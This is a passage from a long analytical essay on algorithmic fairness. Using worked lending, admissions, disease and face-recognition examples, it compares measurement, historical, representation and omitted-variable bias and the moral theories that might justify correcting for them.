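| Yes | Yes | City and rural children start alike and go to equally good schools |
| Yes | No | They start alike, but the rural schools are worse |
| No | Yes | One group inherits a disease more often, and extra treatment makes up for it |
| No | No | One group inherits a disease more often and gets no extra treatment |

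Equal potential is difficult to test, and even to define. Hertweck and colleagues quote Rawls's remark that native endowments "cannot come to fruition" apart from social conditions. Nobody grows up without such conditions, so saying that two groups have equal potential must mean that they would develop equal abilities under the same conditions. Whether they would can depend on what those conditions are. For example, if more children in one group are born short-sighted, the two groups would learn to read equally well in a country where every child gets glasses, but not in a country without glasses.

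### The responsibility argument

Why should a bank care how its applicants came by their abilities? Hertweck and colleagues build an answer on Binns's discussion of luck egalitarianism. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is unfair to make people bear costs because of factors for which they are not responsible.
2. People do not control the circumstances in which they are born and grow up.
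3. Those circumstances shape their abilities and behaviour.
4. People are therefore not responsible for the part of their abilities and behaviour that comes from circumstances.
5. A decision that treats people worse because of that part makes them bear a cost of the kind described in step 1.
6. Decisions should therefore not pass on the effects of circumstances.

The argument supports a conclusion about groups only if we also assume that the groups had equal potential and that free choices do not explain the gap between them. Under these assumptions, the whole gap comes from circumstances, and a decision-maker who wanted to remove the influence of circumstances would expect the groups to fare equally.

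Step 1 uses the same principle that makes the clerks' leniency unjust. Hertweck and colleagues rely on this parallel, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a second argument, based on merit, applies only to measurement bias. A woman whom the clerks marked down had paid as promptly as a man they let off, but the single mother really did pay late, even though the cause was a jump in her childcare costs. The case for ignoring her record therefore rests on responsibility alone.

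This is a weaker case because responsibility is rarely the only consideration. A surgeon may bear no blame for his poor training, but a hospital still has good reason not to let him operate. The argument gives decision-makers a reason to offset the effects of circumstance, but they have to weigh that reason against the interests of everyone else the decision affects. Hertweck and colleagues allow for this by noting that a decision-maker can partially enforce demographic parity.

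The argument also doesn't directly imply demographic parity. In the earlier household example, 10 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are single parents. Half the single parents repay on time, as do five-sixths of everyone else. Suppose the bank has 150 loans to make and wants equal approval rates for men and women with as few late payers as possible. It will make 75 loans to each sex, lending to 75 of the 90 men who are not single parents, all 60 of the women who are not, and 15 of the 40 single mothers. The other 25 single mothers and all ten single fathers get nothing, although under the argument, decisions should not pass on the effects of their circumstances. Equal approval rates offset women's disadvantage as a group but leave most of single parents' disadvantage in place.

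### From equal abilities to equal potential

Hertweck and colleagues use the argument to revise a rule about when to enforce demographic parity. They put the rule together from the theorems and remarks of Friedler and colleagues, who never state it in one place. Under this rule, a decision-maker should use demographic parity if, and only if, there is measurement bias and the groups have equal realised abilities.

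This rule rests on Friedler and colleagues' technical definitions of "fairness" and "non-discrimination", which concern distances between people and groups. Despite their moral-sounding names, the definitions alone give no moral reason to follow the rule. Applied to the single parents, the rule forbids demographic parity, because men and women actually differ in how often they repay on time. This result will not satisfy someone who thinks the difference is itself an injustice.

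Hertweck and colleagues therefore extend the rule by analogy. They argue that if people are no more responsible for life's bias than for measurement bias, both should count as reasons for demographic parity, and the relevant equality should be equality of potential. They then limit the extension to unjust life's bias, because some effects of people's lives are unobjectionable. The table applies each version to the bank, assuming that men and women start with equal potential to repay.

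| Use demographic parity if and only if there is | Lenient clerks | Single parenthood with unjust causes | Free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement bias, and equal realised abilities | Yes | No | No |
| Equal potential, and either measurement bias or any life's bias | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal potential, and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias | Yes | Yes | No |

Without measurement bias, the last version reduces to a worldview that Hertweck and colleagues call "We're All Equal But There Is Injustice". In their hiring example, all groups have the same average potential to sell, but members of one group have less money and more often have to take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships. As a result, they have weaker CVs, which accurately reflect their experience.

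Hertweck and colleagues reject even this version because of two counterexamples, neither of which involves measurement bias. Its wording also causes problems when there is measurement bias. Suppose one group inherits a learning difficulty more often, extra teaching brings its abilities level with the other group's, and a skewed exam then understates the first group's abilities. The original rule would call for demographic parity, but the revised one would not, because the groups did not have equal potential, even though the exam is plainly at fault.

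The revised rule can also require too much correction. Suppose rural applicants have the same potential as city applicants but score 10 points lower. Half the gap comes from a skewed test and half from choices for which the applicants are fully responsible. Because there is some measurement bias, the rule requires complete parity, even though only half the gap is objectionable.

The paper's abstract has a better formulation, which requires demographic parity if and only if unjust social disparities or measurement errors cause the differences between groups. If "cause" means "account for the whole difference", this gives sensible answers in both cases. It also doesn't mention potential.

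### Bedtime stories and a genetic disease

Hertweck and colleagues argue that life's bias is sometimes just, most simply because people make choices. If two people with the same potential end up with different abilities because one practised and the other didn't, a luck egalitarian does not consider the difference unjust. But if two groups had equal potential and one made worse choices on average, something must have caused the difference, and that group's members are unlikely to be responsible for the cause. Hertweck and colleagues answer this objection with two examples.

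In one example, parents read bedtime stories to their children, which can raise the children's measured intelligence. On a view attributed to Andrew Mason, this influence is never unjust. If so, a gap in measured intelligence between two cultures is not unjust merely because parents in one of them read to their children more. Luck egalitarians have to disagree, since children don't choose their parents.

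The other example is a genetic disease that is more common in one population because of its ancestry. Suppose 10% of one group and 2% of another inherit a disposition to the disease, and ordinary care keeps half of the carriers well. Then 5% of the first group and 1% of the second fall ill. If the health service spends more on the first group, so that nine-tenths of its carriers stay well, 1% of each group falls ill. Hertweck and colleagues count the extra spending as life's bias, because it would have created an inequality if the groups had started out equal. For example, if 2% of both groups were carriers, 0.2% of the first group would fall ill, against 1% of the second. Yet a luck egalitarian would approve of the extra spending, because it offsets a disadvantage for which nobody is responsible.

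The disease example shows that life's bias can be just, but it doesn't help justify the word "unjust" in the revised rule, because that rule applies only to groups with equal potential and the groups in the example don't have it. That leaves only the bedtime stories to justify the word, and they can't persuade a luck egalitarian. A luck egalitarian who assumes equal potential will consider nearly every gap in ability between large groups unjust, so it makes little practical difference to them whether the rule includes the word.

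It makes more difference to a follower of Rawls, although his view doesn't simply excuse the effects of bedtime stories. Segall contrasts the two positions in *If you're a luck egalitarian, how come you read bedtime stories to your children?* Luck egalitarians would neutralise the resulting inequalities, in some circumstances even by requiring parents not to read. Rawlsians would mitigate them by preventing the better-read children's skills from turning into social and political advantages later in life.

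This raises a problem for Hertweck and colleagues' rule, which assumes that if a cause is just, there is no moral reason to correct for its effects. Whether a cause is just is a separate question from whether its effects may influence a decision. A Rawlsian of the kind Segall describes, for example, thinks that parents do nothing wrong by reading to their children, but also that a college shouldn't let the resulting advantage decide who gets ahead.

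The two theories also differ over talent, but in practice they often lead to the same judgments. Hertweck and colleagues think that, under either theory, present-day American society is very unjust and much of the life's bias in it is unjust.

### The world as it should be

Mitchell and colleagues use a different division, between statistical and societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. Societal bias consists of objectionable social structures that appear even in representative, accurate data. A cartoon in their paper places societal bias between the world as it should and could be and the world as it is, and statistical bias between the world as it is and the world according to the data.

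Hertweck and colleagues treat statistical bias as another term for measurement bias, but Mitchell and colleagues also use it to cover unrepresentative samples. Societal bias also differs from life's bias, because "the world as it should and could be" is a moral idea and the potential space is a descriptive one. The potential space describes what people are like at the start of life, whereas a claim about how the world should be depends on a moral theory, which Mitchell and colleagues don't supply.

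In the disease example, the extra spending counts as life's bias under Hertweck and colleagues' scheme, and is judged just in a separate step. Under Mitchell and colleagues' scheme, it would not count as societal bias if it brings the world closer to how it should be. Two people could therefore agree about life's bias while disagreeing about whether it is unjust, but they couldn't agree about societal bias without first agreeing, at least roughly, about justice. Even describing life's bias isn't straightforward, though, since someone has to choose the conditions under which to compare the groups' potential.

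Mitchell and colleagues also describe rules that set accurate records aside for moral reasons. In the United States, a bankruptcy disappears from a person's credit report after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Some risk assessments for defendants awaiting trial now exclude missed court appearances after a set period. Each rule rests on a view about how long someone's past should count against them, which people can defend without comparing groups or estimating their potential.

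### Does historical bias presuppose equal potential?

Castelnovo and colleagues claim that whether historical bias is present depends on the assumption that "we're all equal" at the start of life. Baumann and colleagues restate this as an assumption of equal potential. Both teams argue that saying a trait should not depend on sex makes sense only if one already believes in some underlying equality. Otherwise, they say, "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) applies and differences between groups are legitimate.

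The last step is mistaken, because WYSIWYG is only the claim that records are accurate. In one scenario from Baumann and colleagues' own simulation of college admissions, SAT scores accurately reflect applicants' skills, and the gap in scores is historical bias. An admissions officer there would be right to accept WYSIWYG and also right to call the gap unjust.

The rest of the claim is partly right, because to say that unjust conditions enlarged a gap, one needs some idea of how large it would have been without them. If the groups have equal potential and no other innocent cause is at work, the gap would have been zero. But it doesn't have to be zero. Suppose the group in which 10% inherit the disposition gets no care because officials despise its members and have closed its clinics. All its carriers fall ill, so the rates are 10% and 1%, a gap of 9 points. With ordinary care for both groups,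 the gap would have been 4 points. The other 5 points are historical bias, even though the groups never had equal potential.

Whether the remaining 4 points are unjust depends on the theory. A luck egalitarian would call them unjust if extra spending could feasibly remove them. A follower of Rawls would judge the institutions that respond to the inherited difference rather than the difference itself. Both can call a difference between groups unjust even if the groups did not start out equal.

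Equal potential also doesn't guarantee that a gap is unjust. According to Baumann and colleagues, if groups with equal potential have different abilities, unfair treatment must be responsible. They attribute this view to Hertweck and colleagues, who in fact deliberately leave open whether life's bias is unjust and use the bedtime stories as an example of how it might not be. The simulations can't represent this disagreement, or the disease. In the equation for R, the groups differ only by β, so every difference between them counts as bias.

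Some objections to historical bias don't involve comparing groups' potential. Deborah Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that if an action would compound a prior injustice, that is a reason not to do it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* illustrates this with life insurance for a victim of domestic abuse. Abuse raises her risk of dying, so a higher premium would be accurate, but it would also add to the harm her abuser has done.

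Hellman's principle applies only to disadvantages that injustice helped cause, while the responsibility argument applies to any disadvantage a person isn't responsible for. Suppose the bank might refuse two single mothers, one a widow and the other a woman who left a violent husband. A luck egalitarian would want to help both, since neither is responsible for her situation. Hellman's principle clearly covers the woman who left her husband, because he wronged her. It covers the widow only if injustice, and not just bad luck, contributed to her position. Where the principle applies, it gives the bank one reason among others, which the risk of default might outweigh.

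### Fictitious worlds

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, take another approach, which is to specify the world that decisions should be based on. They start from Aristotle's principle that one should treat equals equally and unequals unequally. People differ in endless ways, so somebody has to decide which differences matter for the task. Bothmann and colleagues call the resulting measure a person's worthiness, w, and define a fair treatment as

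t = s(w),

where s never moves in the opposite direction to w. For a lender, w might be the probability that an applicant will repay, and s a rule that approves everyone above a threshold.

Protected attributes change what counts as worthiness. If society decides that a person's ethnicity should not count against her, then its effects on her education or where she lives should not count against her either. The relevant probability is the one she would have in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome. Removing ethnicity from a model's inputs would not produce this probability, because the other inputs would still carry ethnicity's effects.

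Nobody has data from such a world, so researchers have to approximate it. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) describes a method that "warps" real data, then trains a model on the warped data and applies it to warped data. As in Roemer's method, people keep their rank within their own group. For example, a non-white defendant whose number of prior offences is at the 5th percentile for non-white people of the same age is given the number at the 5th percentile for white people of that age.

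Bothmann and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data as an illustration. The largest change in their test data was for a 63-year-old non-white man with 23 priors. The method treated him as having 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 83% to 30%. Much of that fall came from a change in the model, which gave each prior about a third as much weight after training on the warped data. On average, predictions for non-white defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points, though 24% of them received higher predictions than before. The average for white defendants barely changed.

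The method doesn't require separating measurement bias from historical bias. If police arrest non-white people more readily, and poverty also leads some of them to offend, the method removes both effects. This is useful when the data can't distinguish the two, but it also means the results don't show how much of the correction makes the predictions more accurate and how much is a moral adjustment.

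Bothmann and colleagues say that people outside machine learning must answer three normative questions: which attributes to protect, how to define worthiness, and how treatment should depend on it. In the COMPAS illustration, for example, ethnicity was the only protected attribute, so the model kept whatever effects gender had on reoffending. Protecting gender as well would have produced a different fictitious world.

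Other choices are less visible, such as which group's figures to use as the reference. Suppose the bank wants a world in which sex has no effect on who becomes a single parent. At present 10% of its male borrowers and 40% of its female borrowers are single parents. It could give women the men's figure, give men the women's figure, or use the overall figure of 25% for both. Sex would have no effect on repayment in any of these worlds, but the share of borrowers who repay on time would be 80%, 70% or 75% respectively. If the bank refused single parents, it would approve 90%, 60% or 75% of applicants. In their illustration, Bothmann and colleagues use the white distribution as the reference, which is natural if white defendants' records show how the police treat people when ethnicity plays no part, but less so if the police are unduly lenient with white people.

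If the bank chose the men's figure, it would also have to treat 30 of the 40 single mothers as if they were not single parents. It couldn't use their ranks to choose which 30, because all 40 have the same entry in the file. The other ten would be no better off, and neither would the single fathers, because household type is not a protected attribute.

Bothmann and colleagues remove every effect of a protected attribute, whereas some researchers remove only the causal paths they judge unfair. *What Is Fairness?* defends the stricter policy by citing laws that forbid distinguishing between people by such attributes. That inference is disputable, because a law against using sex in lending does not obviously forbid a bank to consider an income that sex has influenced. The paper also says that society has to negotiate which consequences of an attribute it will take responsibility for. At the opposite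 extreme, *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) reserves the word "bias" for direct causal effects that people consider unjustified. By that definition, the gap between the bank's men and women is a disparity but not a bias, because sex affects repayment only through household type.

Each approach also depends on knowing the causes. *Privilege Scores* (2025) calls the need for a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, an obvious drawback of such warping methods. Bothmann and colleagues stress that their COMPAS graph was only an illustration and that the true one would be more complex.

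The fairness criteria do not conflict in the fictitious world, but only because that world is assumed to be equal. According to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), the distribution of outcomes there is the same for every group. Equal base rates are one of the special cases in which the impossibility theorems allow the criteria to be satisfied together. In the real world, base rates still differ, so the criteria still conflict.

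*"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) describes a fair world in which groups may differ. Unbiased decisions in that world satisfy demographic parity if the groups are also assumed to have identical distributions, but the framework doesn't require that assumption. Allowing for differences matters in the case of the inherited disease. A hospital that planned its screening for a world in which ancestry had no effect would expect 1% of the affected group to fall ill, when 5% will do so even with ordinary care. Bothmann and colleagues could reply that the hospital need not treat ancestry as protected for this task. But if discrimination has also closed the group's clinics, the hospital will want a world that keeps the effect of the genes and removes that of the closures. To specify that world, it has to decide which causes of illness are unjust.

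## Representation bias and omitted variable bias

A bank's data can describe everyone in it correctly and still be misleading. Representation bias occurs when the people in the data don't represent the population. Omitted variable bias occurs when the data lacks a relevant variable, and the model may then rely on other variables associated with the protected attribute. Researchers have found these two biases harder to match to a moral view than measurement bias or historical bias.

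### Too few people, or atypical people

Castelnovo and colleagues point out that a group can be under-represented in two ways. A data set may include too few members of the group, though they were chosen at random, or it may include members who are unlike the rest of the group, such as only those with low incomes. Only the second kind of under-representation can create a disparity by itself.

The women in the bank's file are an example of atypical members. Among all customers, men and women both repaid on time 80% of the time, but the women on file came disproportionately from poorer branches, so the file showed a rate of 70% for women. Adding more women in the same proportions from each branch would not help, because a file of 10,000 women would still show about 70%.

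Now suppose the bank has 100 men on file and only 10 women, but it drew the women at random from its female customers. On average, 8 of the 10 will have repaid on time, the same rate as for the men. About one such sample in eight would contain six or fewer women who repaid on time, and more than one in three would contain nine or ten. The estimate for women is unreliable, but it isn't systematically too high or too low.

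The bank draws only one sample and applies the result to every woman who asks for a loan, so a chance pattern in that sample can still affect all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a data set in which, by chance, every borrower named Jamila defaulted. A model might learn to refuse every future applicant with that name. Creel and Hellman, whom the entry cites, think such arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself but can become one if every lender uses the same model or data and Jamila can't borrow anywhere.

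Random undersampling can also worsen the effect of an existing difference between groups. For example, the college's entrance test understates rural applicants' ability, and a model predicts graduation from the score without knowing where applicants come from. Among applicants who score 70, 70% of city students and 80% of rural students graduate, but all get the same prediction. If the data contain equal numbers from each group, the prediction is 75%, which is wrong by 5 points for both. If the data contain nine city students for every rural one, the prediction is 71%, which is wrong by 1 point for city students and 9 points for rural ones. If students with the same score graduated at the same rate in both groups, the prediction would be right whatever the mix.

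### Why the worldviews fit badly

Neither "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) nor "we're all equal" (WAE) covers how people came to be in the file.

In the branch example, both worldviews can be true even though the file shows a ten-point gap. Each entry correctly states whether that person paid on time, and the bank's male and female customers repay equally often. A gap in the data normally means that at least one of the worldviews is false, but that inference assumes that the file covers the same people who are claimed to be equal. Here the file covers 200 borrowers, while the claim of equality concerns all the bank's customers.

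A bank that accepted WYSIWYG would therefore wrongly leave the gap alone. A bank that accepted WAE would rightly remove it, but would probably blame the clerks. To find the real fault, it would have to compare the file with a list of its customers.

Checking for representation bias requires knowing which population the data set should match. Castelnovo and colleagues, and later Baumann and colleagues, define this bias as a failure to represent "the world population". That seems too broad, since a data set for a prostate cancer clinic should contain no women. The data should represent the people the system will be used on.

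### Circumstance or effort

Castelnovo and colleagues offer a moral test for cases where a minority is scarce in the data because it is scarce in the target population, not because anyone collected the data badly. They suggest asking why it is scarce there. Under substantive equality of opportunity, they say, the disparity is not unfair "per se" if the reason is individual effort rather than circumstance.

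This is plausible as a claim about who holds a position. If fewer women than men become aerospace engineers only because fewer want to, a luck egalitarian has no objection to the numbers. But it doesn't follow that a model trained on those numbers treats women fairly. Suppose an employer trains a promotion model on data from 1,000 engineers, of whom 78 are women, and the model is less accurate for women because the data includes so few. This disadvantages the 78 women who did become engineers. There are so few of them because of other women's choices, and luck egalitarians don't hold people responsible for what others choose.

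The words "per se" allow Castelnovo and colleagues to reply that the scarcity is fair but its consequences are not. But then the test does not establish whether the model is fair. The same problem arises when people choose to stay out of the data. A patient who refuses to share her records may have to accept somewhat worse predictions for herself, but her refusal also makes the predictions slightly worse for similar patients who agreed.

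An unjust cause does not always lead to an unjust model. Discrimination might have kept women out of engineering even if the promotion model judged the 78 women as accurately as the men. In that case, they would have a complaint against the universities or employers that discriminated, but not about the model's accuracy.

In their main text, Baumann and colleagues drop the question about circumstance and effort and don't connect representation bias to any worldview. Given these difficulties, that looks like an improvement, because what matters to the people being judged is how well the system works for them, whatever the reason they are scarce in the data.

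### Face analysis and face recognition

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known evidence that a system can work much worse for some groups. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by sex and by skin type, using a dermatological scale for the latter. They then tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classify faces as male or female. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

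Many people, including Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, call these products facial recognition systems, but the products did not identify anyone. Buolamwini and Gebru had no access to the companies' training data, so they could not show that a shortage of darker-skinned women in that data had caused the errors. They found that two widely used collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, which helps explain why good overall scores had hidden the problem.

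The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, NIST reported that the rate of false positives, where an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, varied much less.

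Algorithms have become far more accurate since then, but large gaps remain. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, gives figures for a March 2023 algorithm set to make about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. The comparisons below are between different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

| Group | False matches |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
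| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that differences between groups persisted in NIST's newest results.

Representation bias may explain part of this. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page says that false positives can vary between groups because the training images included too few people from one of them. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. One would expect this if their developers trained them on many such faces, but it doesn't prove that the training data is the cause.

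According to the same page, false negatives come largely from poor photographs, such as under-exposed pictures of dark-skinned people. That is closer to measurement bias, and better lighting would do more to fix it than a larger training set would.

A group can also suffer from being over-represented in the database that an algorithm searches, even though more photographs of the group in the training data may protect its members. In an example of Grother's, a database contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The algorithm falsely matches two members of the smaller group once in 100,000 comparisons, and two members of the larger group once in 10 million. If an operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database, the expected number of false matches is 200 for the smaller group and 8 for the larger one. Doubling the smaller group's entries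 would roughly double its false matches, which in a police database would expose its members to more suspicion.

### Equal accuracy and minimum accuracy

One objection to a model that works worse for some people is that each group has a claim to be judged as accurately as the others. Unlike demographic parity, this standard doesn't require equal approval rates, so people can accept it even if they think the groups really differ.

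Anyone who makes this claim has to say which error they mean. A false match might let a stranger unlock someone's phone or lead police to an innocent person, and equalising the rate of one of these errors can leave the other unequal. Some people's faces are also harder to match. In Grother's presentation, searches with one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who had first been photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier. Teenagers' faces change quickly, so even perfect sampling might not make the system as accurate for them as for adults. A developer could equalise the error rates by making the system worse for adults, but that would help nobody.

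Another answer is that everyone is owed a minimum level of accuracy, however well the system treats others. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes complaints about inaccuracy as non-comparative, meaning that a person can be treated worse than she should be even if everyone else is treated just as badly. If the minimum is 95%, a system that is wrong about 20% of each group violates it even though the error rates are equal. Error rates of 1% for one group and 4% for another would meet the minimum despite the gap between them.

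The minimum accuracy should presumably be higher for an arrest than for unlocking a phone, because more is at stake. Applying any minimum still requires grouping people. An algorithm that makes 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons sounds accurate enough for most purposes, but its false match rate is 1 in 72 when it compares a Nigerian woman over 65 with similar women. To judge whether she gets the accuracy she is owed, someone has to decide which people count as similar to her.

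*On the Site of Predictive Justice* (Lazar and Stone, 2023) proposes that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. Suppose the second group is disadvantaged in the system with error rates of 1% and 4%. If more photographs would change the rates to 1.2% and 2%, the current model is unjust. If the only alternative had rates of 4% and 3.5%, the developer could probably keep the current model, because the advantaged group's error rate would rise by 3 points to lower the other group's by half a point. Under a standard of equal accuracy, all three versions would be unjust.

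Lazar and Stone give two reasons for this priority. It helps remedy past injustice, and it keeps developers from contributing to the practice of treating advantaged people as the norm, which helps sustain injustice. They consider underperformance worse when it is more avoidable, when its cause is more objectionable and when the organisation behind the model is more powerful.

This principle fits representation bias better than the test of circumstance or effort, because it depends on what a developer could do now. It also explains why the same gap might be a serious injustice in a national police system and a minor one in a student's project. Its main weakness is the word "disproportionate", because applying it requires a judgement about how much accuracy one group should give up for another. It also covers only disadvantaged groups. NIST mentions that a badly adjusted camera can produce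 false negatives for very tall people, who could appeal to minimum accuracy but not to this principle, because they are not usually disadvantaged.

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that only calibration is necessary for a fair algorithm. He argues from an imaginary case in which the groups are the people in room A and the people in room B. Lazar and Stone reply that the unequal error rates in this case are merely a statistical effect, with no background injustice and nothing at stake. They accept that the algorithm is fair there, but deny that we can learn much about real groups from this case.

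Narayanan (2026), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, objects that algorithms' statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. Face recognition partly supports him. Grother's presentation includes the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, but people are supposed to review the matches in police investigations, so a false match alone does not jail anyone. Lazar and Stone accept that the justice of outcomes matters more, but they want a separate standard for predictions because developers control predictions and often don't control the decisions. That seems a good reason, though meeting the standard may do little for people if the police use the system carelessly.

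### A missing variable

Missing information can also cause error rates to differ between groups. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) finds that when predictions are uncertain, groups with better average outcomes typically get more false positives and groups with worse average outcomes get more false negatives. For example, a lender that knows little about its applicants will tend to overrate bad risks from groups with higher average repayment and underrate good risks from groups with lower average repayment.

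A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, helps to show how this happens. In the bank's case, one arrow runs from sex to household type, because more of the women are single parents, and another runs from household type to repayment. A third runs from sex to visits to some website. No arrow runs from the website to repayment, but visits are still correlated with late payment because a path leads from the website back to sex, then forward through household type to repayment. Recording household type blocks this path, because people in the same kind of household repay equally often whatever their sex or browsing habits.

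Suppose, as before, that 10 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are single parents, and that half of single parents and five-sixths of everyone else repay on time. Suppose also that 20% of men and 80% of women visit the website, whatever their household type. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying on time is above 75%.

| What the bank knows | Estimated chances | Men approved | Women approved | Punctual women refused |
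|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household type | 50% for single parents, 83% for others | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Sex only | 80% for men, 70% for women | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Website visits only | 72% for visitors, 78% for others | 80 | 20 | 56 |

If the bank doesn't record household type, it refuses women who are not single parents because of a risk they don't have. Recording it corrects that error, but the bank then refuses all 40 single mothers. A luck egalitarian might welcome the correction but object to the refusal of the single mothers.

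Baumann and colleagues say that omitting a relevant variable generally can't create disparities by itself, though it can amplify other biases. The table is consistent with this, since the groups already differed in household type. But "amplify" should include cases where the groups' outcomes don't differ.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 men have a high income and 40 have savings, while 40 of 100 women have a high income and 60 have savings. Within each sex, income and savings are unrelated. People with both repay 90% of the time, people with one repay 70%, and people with neither repay 50%. Men and women therefore repay equally often, 70% of the time. If a bank lends to anyone with at least a 65% chance of repaying and considers both income and savings, it approves 76 men and 76 women. If it considers only income, it approves 60 men and 40 women. Leaving out savings creates a 20-point gap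 in approvals despite equal repayment rates, but only because men and women differ in income and savings.

Whether this is unjust depends partly on why the remaining variables depend on the protected attribute, which Castelnovo and colleagues suggest investigating. If women earn less because of discrimination, a bank that looks only at income passes that injustice on. But even if the difference in income were fair, the women would have a complaint, because the bank ignored evidence that they were good customers. Formal equality of opportunity partly supports this complaint, because savings are a relevant qualification for a loan.

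### When the protected attribute is the missing variable

Formal equality of opportunity also requires the bank to leave sex out. Castelnovo and colleagues observe that this can look fairer, because only relevant attributes affect the decision, but that it makes structural biases harder to correct. One reason is that the protected attribute may itself be the omitted variable, as it was for the college. In medicine, common diabetes risk calculators that ignore race and ethnicity underestimate the risk for Asian, Hispanic and Black patients.

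Correcting an unrepresentative file can require the protected attribute too. In the branch example, 60 of the 100 women on file came from poorer branches, but a representative file would have had 20. The bank could give each of those 60 a weight of one third and each of the other 40 a weight of two. The weighted file would then have 12 punctual women from the poorer branches and 68 from the rest, which gives the correct 80%. Without a record of sex, the bank could adjust only the overall mix of branches. The repayment rates would then be about 83% for men and 76% for women, and the bank could not detect the remaining gap.

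The bank can do this without using sex to judge anyone. It can weight the training data by sex but leave sex out of the model's inputs. It can also keep a record of sex for checks. In the savings example, a bank that compared men and women with the same income would find that the women repaid 4 percentage points more often, a sign that it was missing something. Formal equality of opportunity restricts how an institution judges applicants and does not obviously forbid such checks.

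The conflict is sharper when the model needs the attribute at the moment of decision, as with the college's test. A defender of formal equality could say that ability is the relevant qualification and the college is using an applicant's origin only to read her score correctly. Someone stricter would reply that two applicants with the same score must get the same answer. Reich examines collecting more data as an alternative to leaving data out. A second, sounder test could show each applicant's ability without reference to her origin, and the bank could ask about savings. Both would satisfy the stricter view, but someone would have to pay for the extra information, and applicants would have to disclose more about themselves.

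## What simulations show about telling biases apart and correcting them

Suppose the bank's file contains only each borrower's sex, income and repayment record. As before, it lists 80 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women as having paid on time. The table splits these borrowers by income and shows two ways the file could have come about.

| Borrowers | Recorded as on time | Really on time if the clerks were lenient with men | Really on time if the clerks were accurate |
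|---|---|---|---|
| 70 men with high incomes | 64 | 61 | 64 |
| 30 men with low incomes | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| 70 women with high incomes | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 30 women with low incomes | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the clerks were lenient, they overlooked a third of the men who paid late. Men and women with the same income then repay equally often, and the gap in the records is measurement bias. If the clerks were accurate, women repay less often than men with the same income, perhaps because more women are raising children alone, which this file doesn't record. If unjust conditions explain the lower repayment, the gap is historical bias.

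Both histories lead to exactly the same file, so every average, correlation and fairness test that the bank can calculate from it comes out the same. A file of 200,000 borrowers in the same proportions would be no more help. To see why, write Y′ for what a borrower really did, Y for the record, x for income and a for sex. Then

P(Y = 1 | x, a) = P(Y = 1 | Y′ = 1, a) × P(Y′ = 1 | x, a) + P(Y = 1 | Y′ = 0, a) × P(Y′ = 0 | x, a).

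The bank can calculate the left side, but every term on the right involves Y′, which the bank has not observed. Many combinations of those terms give the same total. For low-income men, the total is 16/30 whether the clerks are lenient (1 × 9/30 + 1/3 × 21/30) or accurate (1 × 16/30 + 0 × 14/30).

Which model is better depends on whether the clerks were accurate or lenient. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying on time is above 50%. A model that uses sex approves all the men and the 70 women with high incomes. A blinded model pools the sexes and refuses all 60 low-income borrowers, because only 25 of them repaid on time. If the clerks were accurate, the model that uses sex is right about 81% of borrowers and the blinded one about 80%. If the clerks were lenient, the figures are 76% and 82%. But a bank that tests both models against its own records will get 81%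 and 80% in either case.

### What the file can rule out

Weerts and colleagues say nobody can observe measurement bias from the data alone. They suggest that software should flag unequal base rates as a possible sign of historical or measurement bias, and then ask the user about them.

The data can still rule out some explanations. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world that we see only through biased data, and derive conditions the data must meet if a given kind of bias is present. In their model, label bias changes recorded outcomes and selection bias removes people from the data, both at rates that depend only on a person's group and true outcome. They prove that label bias makes the recorded repayment rate a straight-line function of the true rate, while selection bias multiplies the odds of repayment by a constant.

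Both results apply to the bank's file. Suppose men and women with the same income actually repay equally often. Favier and colleagues call this assumption "We're All Equal", a name Friedler and colleagues had used for equality between whole groups. If selection bias created the gap, men's recorded odds of repayment should exceed women's by the same factor at every income. In the table the factor is about 1.6 for high incomes (64 to 6 against 61 to 9) and 2.7 for low incomes (16 to 14 against 9 to 21). With so few borrowers this difference could be chance, but the same difference in a file of 200,000 would rule out this form of selection bias.

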